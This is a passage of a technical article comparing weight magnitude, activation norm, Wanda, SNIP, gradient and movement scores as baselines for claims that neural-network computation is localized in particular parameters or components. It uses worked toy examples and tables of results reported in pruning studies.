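# Weight magnitude, gradient saliency and Fisher information as baselines for localizing computation in neural networks

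## What a localization claim says and what a baseline tests

Localization means identifying the parameters or components of a neural network that are responsible for a given behavior or piece of knowledge. It is a common first step in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. A typical result is that a small group of components performs a grammatical task, or that certain middle layers hold facts about landmarks.

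Pruning shrinks a network by removing parts of it, and the usual ways of choosing those parts take much less computation than mechanistic methods. Each gives every weight an importance score: the weight's size (magnitude), the slope of the error with respect to it (gradient saliency), or the sensitivity of the outputs to it (Fisher information). Researchers can compute these scores without any hypothesis about how the network works, so they make good baselines. If the parts that a mechanistic method selects do no better in some test than the parts with the largest weights, then passing that test is no evidence that the method found anything magnitude would have missed.

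### Weights, loss and the parts of a language model

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training compares the network's outputs with targets, combines the errors into one number, the loss, and changes the weights to lower it. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Curvature is how fast that slope changes. Where curvature is high, a small change in the weight soon makes a large difference to the loss. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for each pair of weights. Its diagonal entries are the curvatures for individual weights, and its other entries show how changing one weight alters the slope for another.

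Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the usual design as a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) block. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP block processes each position separately, and its hidden units are the model's neurons. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, a running vector that passes to the next layer. Each head or neuron is a component made up of many weights.

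### Masks, patching and what a baseline adds

In practice, a localization method produces a mask, which marks the parameters or components it selects. The budget is the share of these that it selects.

The standard tool in language models is activation patching: replacing an activation (the numbers a component computes on some input) in one run with its value from another run and measuring how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out three runs. The model processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", while the researcher stores the activations; then a corrupted prompt about the Colosseum; then the corrupted prompt again, with one component's activation swapped for the stored one. The component's score is

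normalized recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the gap, in that run, between the model's raw scores (logits) for "Paris" and for "Rome". A value of 1 means that the swap restored the clean result in full, and 0 that it did nothing.

A rule that picks components by such an intervention is a causal selector. It provides evidence that inspecting weights cannot, because it shows that changing the component changes the output. Still, this evidence supports less than it may seem to. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether the component suffices for the behavior, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the behavior needs it. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that patching activations finds where information takes effect during a run, which may not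 be where the weights that produce it are. A location also doesn't explain a mechanism, so someone can know that layer 16 matters for a fact without knowing what layer 16 computes. Finally, each component needs its own forward pass, as Zhang and colleagues note, so testing billions of weights one at a time is infeasible.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a baseline affects a localization claim. Following an earlier report of neurons behind a model's false answers, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues trained a sparse classifier on neuron activity to tell questions a model always got right from questions it always got wrong. For the small open model Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions, the classifier used 9 of 348,160 MLP neurons (0.0026%) and worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Switching off these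 nine neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. More than half of the drop therefore also appeared with random neurons. The drop for the nine neurons was statistically significant, but the test compared it with no intervention rather than with the random neurons. The paper interprets the result as a causal effect beyond the random baseline, which would make that effect about one percentage point.

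Cavus and colleagues also found that, across three sets of questions, 19 of 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. They therefore separate a detection claim (the activity of these neurons carries information about errors) from a localization claim (these neurons, and not others, are responsible). Their data support the detection claim much better than the localization claim.

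### Deleting, training and freezing

A mask over weights can be used in three ways: to delete the selected weights, to train only those weights, or to freeze them. Deleting them means setting them to zero and keeping them there. Training only the selected weights means holding all the others at their current values. Freezing the selected weights means holding them at their current values while the rest of the network trains.

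Deleting a weight and training it test different properties. The deletion effect is the change in loss when a researcher removes the weight. The training effect is how much training that weight alone can reduce the loss. People informally call both "importance", which is confusing because a weight can rank first on one and last on the other.

The scores that are quick to compute grew out of the deletion question. At the end of the 1980s networks were small, but researchers already worried that surplus weights made them generalize badly, and asked which parts they could remove with the least harm to performance. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They said they wanted to understand the network as well as improve it. They did not trust large weights as a sign of relevance, because the effects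 of several large connections may cancel, or the receiving units may be so close to saturation that further input hardly changes them. Measuring relevance directly takes a pass through the training set for every unit, so they estimated it from a derivative instead.

One of their tests used drawings of trains, each described by seven features, which the network had to classify as eastbound or westbound. Either of two pairs of features was enough to do this. The procedure reduced the inputs to one of these pairs in all 100 runs. Random removal would do so 9.5% of the time (2 of the 21 possible pairs), so this early work already included a random baseline.

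Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, asked the same thing about single weights. They defined the saliency of a weight as the change in error from deleting it, and approximated that change with a Taylor series, which predicts the loss nearby from the slope and curvature at the present point. Take one weight with value w, slope g and curvature h. Moving it by an amount d changes the loss by roughly g·d + ½·h·d². Deletion is the move d = −w, which gives

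deletion effect ≈ −g·w + ½·h·w²

Le Cun and colleagues pruned only after training had converged, when the slopes are zero, so they kept only the second term. On a digit-reading network with 2,578 free parameters, deleting the weights with the lowest estimates first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion raised the error too much to plot on the same scale.

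The same expansion gives the other effect. If h is positive, the best single move is d = −g/h, and it lowers the loss by

training effect ≈ g² / (2h)

Only the first formula contains the weight's current value w. Early pruning work could ignore this difference because g is zero for every weight in a converged network. Training any weight further on the old data therefore has a negligible effect, so weights can be ranked only by the effect of removing them. Fine-tuning continues training on a new task, which makes the slopes nonzero again.

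### A model with three weights

The two effects differ in a model small enough to work out by hand. Its output is y = w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3, with weights w = (2, 1, 0). The loss is half the squared error, averaged over two cases. Case A has inputs x = (0.1, 1, 2) and target 2.2. Case B has inputs x = (0.1, 1, −2) and target 0.2. The output is 1.2 in both cases, which is 1 too low for A and 1 too high for B. Half the squared error is 0.5 in each case, so the loss is 0.5.

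Deleting w1 lowers both outputs to 1.0. The errors become 1.2 on A and 0.8 on B, and the loss is (0.72 + 0.32)/2 = 0.52, a rise of 0.02. Deleting w2 lowers both outputs to 0.2, so the errors are 2 on A and 0 on B. The loss is then (2 + 0)/2 = 1, a rise of 0.5. Deleting w3 changes nothing because w3 is already zero.

Training gives a different order. The inputs x1 and x2 are the same in both cases, so changing w1 or w2 moves both outputs together. Since 1.2 is already the best compromise between the two targets, training either weight alone does not reduce the loss. But w3 multiplies the one input that differs, so raising w3 to 0.5 adds 1 to the output in A and subtracts 1 in B. Both outputs then match their targets, and the loss falls by 0.5 to zero.

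| Weight | Value | Slope | Curvature | Deletion effect | Training effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |
| w2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| w3 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two approximate formulas are exact here because the loss is quadratic in the weights. If a method can select only one weight, it should select w2 for a deletion test and w3 for a training test. Training w3 alone reaches the same loss as training all three weights, but if w3 is frozen, the loss stays at 0.5 however long the other two train.

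A mask usually contains many weights, and their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Deleting w1 and w2 together raises the loss by 0.72, while their separate effects sum to 0.52. The difference of 0.2 is the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian for that pair (0.1) multiplied by both weights. Le Cun and colleagues ignored such entries, and their predicted total increase in loss stayed close to the true one for roughly the first 800 deletions, then diverged from it.

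### The same split in language models

Evidence from real networks is messier but points to the same conclusion. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) studied single weights whose removal severely degrades a model. In OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion parameters, zeroing two of them raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) from 13 to almost 48,000. Accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to guessing. But the large effect of deleting these weights did not make them good ones to train. Training only the top 100 such weights, or the top 8,192, lowered accuracy to about 25%, while training 4,096 random positions in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64.2%.

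That contrast is striking, but it has some weak points. The random control is a single run on a single model. The trained sets are also far larger than the pair of weights whose joint deletion effect the team had measured. And a collapse to guessing is worse than no training effect, since leaving the weights unchanged would have avoided it. All the runs used the same learning rate, and more than a third of the targeted weights moved by over 10% of their original value. It seems quite possible that the steps were too big for weights with such high curvature and that smaller steps might have done less harm.

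In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model and an image model and found that the largest gradients tend to fall on small weights, which magnitude pruning would delete first. The tendency is loose. In the image model, some of the weights with the top 0.001% of gradients were outside the smallest tenth by magnitude. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards for correct answers, and found that small weights changed more often than chance would predict. Rounding explains part of this, because the usual 16-bit number format loses a tiny change to a large weight but keeps the same change to a small one.

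A deletion effect can also be negative, meaning that removal helps. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models only by learning which weights to set to zero in one matrix of each MLP block, and left all other weights unchanged. Deleting under 0.05% of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its accuracy on grade-school math problems from 60.3% to 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for ordinary fine-tuning of every weight. The smallest Llama they tried, with 1 billion parameters, also improved greatly but reached only 54.4%, compared with 60.5% for full fine-tuning.

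## Weight magnitude and activation size

The magnitude score of a weight is its absolute value. Computing it requires only a scan of the stored weights, without any data or running the model. In *MechSparse*, Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) scored a model with 8 billion parameters this way in about 11 seconds, while activation patching took about 100 minutes on the same model.

### From scores to a mask

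To make a mask, a researcher ranks the weights by score and selects the highest, up to the budget. Pruning uses the same ranking but deletes the smallest weights. A mask over heads or neurons needs one score per component, so the researcher combines the scores of its weights by taking their sum, average, maximum or L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Sums and L2 norms favor components with more weights. This doesn't affect comparisons between neurons in the same layer, which all have the same number of weights. But in the model that Ha Xuan and colleagues studied, an MLP block has roughly a hundred times as many weights as an attention head, so a sum would rank nearly every block above every head.

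The mask also depends on which weights are ranked together. Suppose matrix A has weights of size 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, matrix B has weights of size 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the mask selects half of the weights. Ranking within each matrix selects two weights from A and two from B. Ranking over the whole network selects 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, which is three from A and one from B.

In a real model, ranking over the whole network can bias the mask toward certain depths. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression*, found that weights and activations get larger on average in later layers, while gradients get smaller. The layers' effects on the loss followed neither trend. A whole-network magnitude mask would therefore favor late layers, and a gradient mask would favor early ones, for reasons unrelated to the task.

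Magnitude pruning can also rank weights within groups smaller than a matrix. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removed the smallest half of the weights in LLaMA-7B, an open language model, and changed only the groups within which weights were ranked. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to 17.29 when the groups were whole matrices, to 13.41 when each group held the weights feeding one output, and to 8.86 when each group held the weights coming from one input. A mechanistic method that outperforms magnitude under one grouping could easily do worse than magnitude under another.

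### Why small weights are usually cheap to delete

The theoretical case for magnitude comes from the deletion estimate in *Optimal Brain Damage*, which for a converged network is

saliency = ½·h·w²

If the curvature h is the same for every weight, sorting weights by saliency gives the same order as sorting them by absolute value. Le Cun and colleagues accepted magnitude as a reasonable starting point under that condition. They designed their own method for the usual case, in which curvatures differ. They could compute the curvatures with about as much computation as a gradient requires, and Fisher information offers another estimate.

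Unequal curvature may distort a magnitude ranking less than expected, because saliency is proportional to the square of the weight but only linearly to the curvature. A weight ten times as large as another has the higher saliency unless its curvature is more than a hundred times lower. Magnitude therefore ranks weights fairly well when their sizes vary widely and their curvatures don't. The three-weight model doesn't meet this condition, because w1 is only twice as large as w2 and its curvature is a hundred times lower. A fourfold difference in curvature would be enough to cancel w1's advantage in size.

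Another weakness of this saliency is that it ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. Hassibi and Stork (1992) used the whole Hessian in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* and reported that both magnitude pruning and *Optimal Brain Damage* often remove the wrong weights.

### Magnitude pruning in practice

By 2019 researchers had proposed more elaborate pruning methods, and there were many of them. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compared magnitude pruning with two of these in over 4,000 experiments on a translation transformer and the image classifier ResNet-50. The two were variational dropout, which learns a noise level for each weight and removes the noisiest weights, and L0 regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss for every weight that isn't zero.

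On the transformer, variational dropout and L0 regularization produced the best models at low to moderate levels of pruning, and magnitude pruning did at high levels. On ResNet-50, L0 regularization never produced a usable pruned model, while variational dropout at first matched or beat magnitude pruning. Gale and colleagues then changed how they did magnitude pruning by leaving the first layer unpruned, limiting how much they pruned the last one, and training for one and a half times as many steps. With these changes, magnitude pruning beat variational dropout at all but the most extreme levels. A network with 80% of its weights removed classified 76.52% of images correctly, compared with 76.69% for the full network.

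None of these changes improved the score itself. The original recipe pruned every layer by the same fraction, which at 98% left the first layer with 188 weights. Variational dropout learned to prune that layer less. Part of its early lead therefore came from how it distributed pruning across layers, and a mechanistic method can gain the same kind of lead over a magnitude mask that distributes pruning badly.

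If a network keeps training after pruning, good performance is weak evidence that the deleted weights were unimportant to begin with. Gale and colleagues found that even random pruning gave surprisingly reasonable translation models, and suggested that the network recovers from the damage as it trains. Le Cun and colleagues deleted 1,500 of the 2,578 parameters in their digit reader, and after retraining it performed almost as well as before.

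Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often prune without it, and magnitude does much worse in that setting. When Sun and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights without retraining, magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of 17.29, compared with about 7.2 for the best methods that use data. The gap varies a lot between models. Magnitude pruning gave 20.21 for LLaMA-13B but 6.37 for LLaMA-2-13B.

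Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to a few dimensions of the hidden state whose values are about 100 times larger than typical ones. Earlier work had found this pattern in models above roughly 6 billion parameters. A small weight multiplied by one of these large values can affect the output more than a large weight multiplied by a typical value.

### What weight size leaves out

The magnitude score does not depend on data, so it gives the same mask for every task, including tasks as different as arithmetic and translation. If a mechanistic method finds one set of heads for each task, and deleting a set harms only its own task, no single magnitude mask can reproduce that pattern. But if the magnitude mask matches the mechanistic masks on both tasks, the tests are probably measuring general importance to the network, and they do not support a claim about where either task is computed.

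A different objection is that magnitude can change while the function stays the same. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Unit A multiplies its input x by 2, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by 3. A second version of A has its incoming weight multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight divided by 10. The table compares both versions with another unit, B.

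| Unit | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Sum of magnitudes | Activation at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| A, rescaled | 20 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 20 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The two versions of A give the same output for every x, and deleting either has the same effect. But B ranks above A before the rescaling and far below it afterwards. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) describes this symmetry for a broad class of ReLU networks. It uses the product of the weights along each path from input to output, which rescaling does not change (2 × 3 and 20 × 0.3 are both 6). Rescaling also leaves the saliency from *Optimal Brain Damage* unchanged, because multiplying a weight by 10 divides its curvature by 100.

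Most current language models don't use plain ReLU units, but their weights can be rescaled in the same way. In the gated MLP block that Zhang and colleagues describe as the common modern design, each neuron's value is a gate times a linear function of the input. Multiplying the weights of that linear function by 10 and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by 10 leaves the block's output unchanged. The same rescaling works for the value and output matrices of an attention head.

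The practical effect of this is less clear. Training often includes a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which favors balanced versions of a unit. That sum is 13 for A and about 400 for its rescaled version. A trained network is therefore unlikely to contain many units as unbalanced as the rescaled one, but smaller imbalances could still change the order of components with similar scores.

### Activation norm and Wanda

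The simplest score that uses data is the activation norm, the average size of a component's activations on task inputs. Ha Xuan and colleagues averaged over 64 prompts, which took about 19 seconds. For one task, the resulting mask was better than patching for choosing where to place small trainable adapters.

However, a component with large activations may not matter. Zhang and colleagues note that a later layer may cancel them, and that a relevant component will score low if the chosen inputs don't elicit the behavior. Components that are highly active on all text will also score high for every task. A common remedy is to compare each neuron's average activation on two kinds of text, such as positive and negative writing, and select the neurons with the largest difference. The rescaling objection also applies to activation size. In the table above, A's activation rises from 2 to 20 although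 its output stays the same.

Wanda, the method that Sun and colleagues proposed, combines the two sizes:

Wanda score = |w| · ‖x‖

Here x is the input that the weight multiplies, and ‖x‖ is its L2 norm over a sample of text. The method needs forward passes but no gradients. Sun and colleagues used 128 text sequences, but a single sequence worked nearly as well. With half of LLaMA-7B's weights deleted, perplexity was 7.66 using one sequence and 7.26 using 128.

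The formula follows from the Taylor argument with one more step. A weight w adds w·x to the total input of some output unit. Changing w by d therefore changes that total by d·x, and the curvature for the weight is

h = c·x²

where c is the curvature of the loss with respect to the unit's total input. Putting this into ½·h·w² gives ½·c·w²·x². All weights feeding the same unit share the same c, so within that group the saliency ranks weights by |w|·|x|. Averaging over many inputs turns |x| into the norm, provided that c doesn't vary much along with x. Ranking across units would also require c to be similar for all of them.

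This probably explains why Wanda works best when it ranks each weight only against others that feed the same output. On LLaMA-7B, that grouping gave a perplexity of 7.26, compared with 7.95 for ranking within the whole matrix. With this grouping, rescaling a unit also doesn't change which weights Wanda selects. The unit's incoming weights all grow by the same factor, which keeps their order, and each outgoing weight shrinks exactly as much as its input grows. If weights are instead ranked against others from the same input, ‖x‖ is a common factor, so Wanda and magnitude select the same weights and both give a perplexity of 8.86. Grouping alone therefore lowers magnitude's perplexity from 17.29 to 8.86, most of the way to Wanda's 7.26. Sun and colleagues did not find the same benefit from ranking by output in image classifiers, so the best grouping seems to depend on the kind of model.

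In the three-weight model, the inputs for w1, w2 and w3 over the two cases are (0.1, 0.1), (1, 1) and (2, −2), which gives these scores:

| Weight | Magnitude | Input norm | Wanda | Deletion effect | Training effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0 |
| w2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0 |
| w3 | 0 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Magnitude ranks w1 first, although deleting it has almost no effect. Wanda ranks all three weights correctly for deletion, and in this example the deletion effect is exactly a quarter of the squared Wanda score. But because w3 is zero, Wanda gives it a score of zero, as would any score that multiplies by the weight, even though w3 is the only weight worth training.

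The input norm ranks w3 first only because of the units used for x3. If x3 were 0.02 and −0.02, its norm would be the lowest of the three, yet training would still remove the whole loss by raising w3 to 50 instead of 0.5. Real fine-tuning takes a limited number of small steps and might never reach 50, so a weight with a large input norm can still have an advantage in a training test.

### Channel scores in a mixture-of-experts model

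Ding and colleagues compared these scores directly in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP block contains many small networks (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. A channel is a single dimension of the vectors inside an expert, together with the attached weights. They deleted half of the channels, then briefly fine-tuned the model on general instructions. They varied only the score used to rank the channels.

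The tests were ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Channel score | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 40.4 | 61.5 | 34.2 |
| Activation norm | 40.0 | 58.2 | 30.5 |
| Gradient | 39.0 | 51.7 | 26.8 |
| Activation × gradient | 38.7 | 46.3 | 26.2 |
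| SNIP (weight × gradient) | 39.2 | 41.5 | 24.4 |
| Wanda, summed over outputs | 38.2 | 33.7 | 28.7 |
| Weight magnitude | 38.0 | 25.9 | 18.9 |

The third and fourth rows use the gradient of the loss with respect to the channel's activations, while SNIP uses the gradient with respect to the channel's weights.

The six scores give results within 2 points of each other on ARC-Challenge but spread over 32 points on GSM8K. Even the worst ARC-Challenge result is only 2.4 points below the unpruned model, so pruning half of the channels leaves almost no damage for a better score to prevent. A tie between a mechanistic mask and a magnitude mask on a test like this is therefore nearly uninformative. The damage is much more visible on GSM8K, possibly because a math problem requires the model to write out several correct steps, and one mistake can spoil the answer.

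The ranking of the scores is less certain than the size of the GSM8K gaps suggests. Each result appears to come from a single run, and there is no random mask for comparison. Wanda is second on HumanEval and second to last on GSM8K, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, and Wanda leads the gradient score there by three. Wanda's poor GSM8K result also doesn't contradict the argument for it, which concerns single weights that feed the same output. Ding and colleagues summed over outputs and ranked whole channels. Their procedure also sets the number of channels to keep in each layer and expert partly from how concentrated the scores are. Changing the score could therefore change how many channels are kept in each layer and expert, as well as which ones.

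The choice of data may matter as much as the choice of score. For the math test, Ding and colleagues computed the data-based scores on GSM8K problems. In a separate experiment with milder pruning and 4-bit weights, GSM8K accuracy was 61.1% when they computed the scores on GSM8K training problems and 9.2% when they used general web text. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge again changed little (37.1% and 35.9%). So activation norm is a strong baseline for a mechanistic method only if both are computed on the same task inputs.

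## Gradient saliency and movement scores

Gradient scores, unlike magnitude and activation size, depend on whether the model's output is right or wrong, because they use the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. A single backward pass, from the loss back through the network, computes the slopes for all weights. Researchers can use these slopes to estimate either the deletion effect or the training effect.

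### SNIP as an estimate of the deletion effect

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, set out to prune a network once, before training it. Their derivation gives each weight w a multiplier c, so that the network uses c·w instead of w. Setting c to 1 leaves the weight as it is, and setting c to 0 deletes it. Comparing the loss at these two settings gives the exact deletion effect, but doing so for millions of weights takes millions of forward passes. Lee and colleagues therefore let c vary continuously and took the slope of the loss with respect to c at c = 1. By the chain rule, this slope is the weight times its ordinary gradient g, and the score is its absolute value:

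SNIP score = |w·g|

The SNIP score, |g·w|, is the size of the first term in the Taylor estimate of the deletion effect, −g·w + ½·h·w². *Optimal Brain Damage* dealt with converged networks and kept only the second term. Lee and colleagues applied SNIP to untrained networks, where gradients are large. A pretrained language model has small average gradients on text like its training data, so SNIP leaves out most of the deletion effect there. On an unfamiliar task, the gradients are larger and the score captures more of the effect.

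*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle et al., 2020) writes the gradient of a weight on one example as a·s, where a is the activation that the weight multiplies and s is the derivative of the loss with respect to the receiving unit's total input. The SNIP score is then |w|·|a|·|s|, and the Wanda score for a single input is |w|·|a|. All weights feeding the same unit share s, so SNIP and Wanda rank those weights identically on a single token. The rankings can differ when a researcher compares weights across units or averages scores over tokens with different values of s.

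### Gradient magnitude and the training effect

The gradient-magnitude score, |g|, ignores the weight's size. Lee and colleagues warn against confusing it with their score, which uses w·g, because w·g measures how the loss responds to a proportional change in the weight, while g measures how it responds to an added amount. Training makes additive changes. A gradient-descent step of size η adds −η·g to each weight, which lowers the loss by about η·g² per weight. So |g| estimates how fast training would start to use a weight, whatever its current value. If all weights have the same curvature h, |g| also ranks them in the same order as the full training effect, g²/(2h). SalUn, a method for making models unlearn data, selects weights by this score.

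*LoSiA* (Wang, Qi and Xu, 2025) gives a more formal argument. It compares two copies of a model after one gradient-descent step, one with every weight trained and one with only a subset trained. The mean squared difference between the copies is at most a constant times the sum of the squared gradients of the untrained weights, so training the weights with the largest gradients gives the tightest bound. But the algorithm ranks weights by an estimate of the effect of deleting them, built from w·g and smoothed over batches. That estimate is zero for a weight at zero, even if its gradient is large. Zhou and colleagues found that the largest gradients tend to fall on small weights, which suggests that rankings by gradient and by this estimate could often disagree.

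Wang and colleagues also found that the best subset of neurons changes during training, so they repeat the selection at intervals. Only a small core of neurons stayed selected throughout. A gradient mask computed before fine-tuning therefore predicts the best subset only for the first steps.

Rescaling can change gradient magnitude's ranking of weights, but it leaves SNIP unchanged. Take the ReLU unit A from the magnitude table, with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3, and suppose that the loss has slope 1 for the unit's output at x = 1. The slopes are 3 for the incoming weight and 2 for the outgoing one. In the rescaled version, with weights 20 and 0.3, they are 0.3 and 20. The product w·g is 6 in all four cases, so the SNIP scores stay the same, but gradient magnitude now ranks the outgoing weight above the incoming one. This reversal isn't a defect for predicting training, because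 plain gradient descent would change the outgoing weight of the rescaled unit much more than the incoming one.

### Loss, tokens, examples and absolute values

"The gradient" for a task is not a single thing, and several choices can change the mask.

Gradient saliency can be computed from the training loss, which for language models is usually the negative log-probability of the correct token. The gradient of this loss shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain. If a model is almost sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the prompt produces almost no gradient, and the weights that store the fact score low. The difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" doesn't level off in this way, so its gradient remains informative.

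The score also depends on which tokens the loss covers. A loss averaged over the whole sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" includes the loss for predicting "Tower" after "Eiffel", which has little to do with location. A score for the fact should use only the loss on the last token, "Paris".

Lee and colleagues varied the number of examples used to compute SNIP scores on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With a single image of an 8, the surviving first-layer weights traced that 8. Larger batches gave masks closer to the average of all digits and pruned networks with lower error. Batches from a single class traced the outline of that class, which Lee and colleagues took as clear evidence that the method removes unimportant connections. The evidence seems weaker than that, because each first-layer score has the pixel's value as a factor. A weight attached to the dark background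 therefore scores low whatever the network does with it, and activation norm would probably trace much the same outlines.

The easiest choice to overlook is whether to take absolute values before or after averaging over examples. In the three-weight model, the gradients are (−0.1, −1, −2) on case A and (0.1, 1, −2) on case B. Their mean is (0, 0, −2) because the gradients for w1 and w2 cancel.

| Score | w1 | w2 | w3 |
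|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude, from the mean gradient | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient magnitude, absolute values per example | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| SNIP, from the mean gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SNIP, absolute values per example | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Deletion effect | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Training effect | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Deleting w2 raises the loss on A by 1.5 and lowers it on B by 0.5, so the average loss rises by 0.5. The first-order estimates of these changes are +1 and −1, which cancel, so the SNIP score computed from the mean gradient is zero. That is the correct first-order estimate of the average change, but it is useless here because the whole average change comes from curvature.

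Taking absolute values per example prevents the cancellation and ranks the weights correctly for deletion. But the score then estimates how much deleting a weight changes the loss on individual examples, in either direction. A weight that helps on half of the examples and does equal harm on the rest will score high, even if deleting it hardly changes the average loss.

Batch size can affect how much gradients cancel in a saliency score without the researcher noticing. Training software normally returns a gradient already averaged over a batch. If a researcher takes the absolute value of each batch gradient and then averages across batches, gradients of opposite sign cancel within batches but not between them. The same thousand examples can then give one mask in batches of 1 and another in batches of 100.

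### Movement scores

*Movement Pruning* (Sanh, Wolf and Rush, 2020) addresses a problem with using weight magnitude as a score in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning leaves weights close to their pretrained values, so the weights that were smallest before it are mostly the smallest after it, whatever the task. Sanh, Wolf and Rush wanted a score that depends on how fine-tuning changes the weights.

Their method stores a score next to each weight. At every training step the model runs with only the top-scoring weights switched on, and gradient descent updates the weights and the scores together. Selecting the top few percent has no usable slope, because a slight change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was. Sanh and colleagues get around this with the straight-through estimator, a standard device that ignores the selection step in the backward pass. The slope of the loss for a score then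 comes out as w·g. Since gradient descent subtracts slopes, the score after many steps is, apart from a learning rate,

movement score = −Σ w·g

summed over training steps. A step adds to the score when w and g have opposite signs, which is when the update pushes the weight away from zero.

Each term −w·g is also the first-order estimate of the effect of deleting the weight, so a movement score is the SNIP score with the sign kept, summed over fine-tuning. A positive term means that deleting the weight would raise the loss, and a negative term means that deleting it would lower the loss. SNIP ranks both kinds of weight high. Lee and colleagues argue that a connection with a strong effect in either direction should stay so that training can adjust its weight. Sanh and colleagues prove that the training loss falls when a newly top-scoring weight replaces another in the mask, provided that the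 loss is smooth and the learning rate is small. The proof fails if the score uses absolute values.

A movement score is a sum over a fine-tuning run. With a single gradient evaluation it is only a signed SNIP score, and a weight at zero adds nothing to its score until training has moved it. In the three-weight model, the first evaluation gives (0, 0, 0). A step of size 0.2 then raises w3 to 0.4 and changes its slope from −2 to −0.4. The second evaluation adds 0.4 × 0.4, so the scores become (0, 0, 0.16). Movement therefore identifies the one weight worth training, which SNIP misses under either way of averaging, but it does so only after training has begun. Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned for 6 to 10 passes through the data, so movement takes far more computation than the other scores.

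The name "movement score" is slightly misleading, because the score depends on a weight's size as well as how far it moves. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the score is roughly the growth in w² divided by twice the step size, so a weight that doesn't change scores about zero, however large it is. A weight that goes from 2 to 2.1 adds 0.41 to its square, while one that goes from 0 to 0.5 adds only 0.25. The first weight therefore scores higher, although it moved only a fifth as far.

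Sanh and colleagues tested the method on BERT, an early language model, by pruning a part of it that has about 84 million parameters. The tasks were SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage), MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and QQP (spotting duplicate questions). The table gives F1, a measure of word overlap, for SQuAD and accuracy for the others.

| Task and unpruned result | Weights kept | Magnitude | Movement |
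|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, 88.1 | 10% | 78.5 | 81.7 |
| SQuAD, 88.1 | 3% | 54.5 | 76.3 |
| MNLI, 84.5 | 10% | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| MNLI, 84.5 | 3% | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| QQP, 91.4 | 10% | 78.8 | 89.1 |
| QQP, 91.4 | 3% | 72.1 | 85.6 |

When more than 70% of the weights were kept, the order reversed. Magnitude pruning lost little or no performance, while movement pruning got worse quickly even when few weights were removed. The reason may be the one shown by w2 in the three-weight model, which gets a movement score of zero because training doesn't change it, even though deleting it would raise the loss by 0.5. A pretrained model probably contains many such weights, which fine-tuning leaves alone but the task still depends on. A mechanistic mask that beats movement when most weights are kept may therefore have beaten only the weaker of the two baselines.

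### Attribution patching as the same expansion

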